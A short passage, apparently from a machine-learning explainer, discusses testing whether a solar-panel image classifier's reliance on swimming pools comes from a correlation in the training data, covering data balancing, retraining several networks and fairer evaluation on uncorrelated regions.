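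Balancing the training data is safer than painting over every pool, because a new network could learn to recognise the painted patches. Several networks are needed because a single one might avoid pools by chance. Retraining shows whether the link between pools and panels in the training data caused the reliance on pools, and whether removing that link fixes it, but it doesn't explain the original network. The new networks may be less accurate on the ordinary test set, where pools still help to predict panels, so a fairer comparison uses tiles from a region where pools and panels are unrelated.
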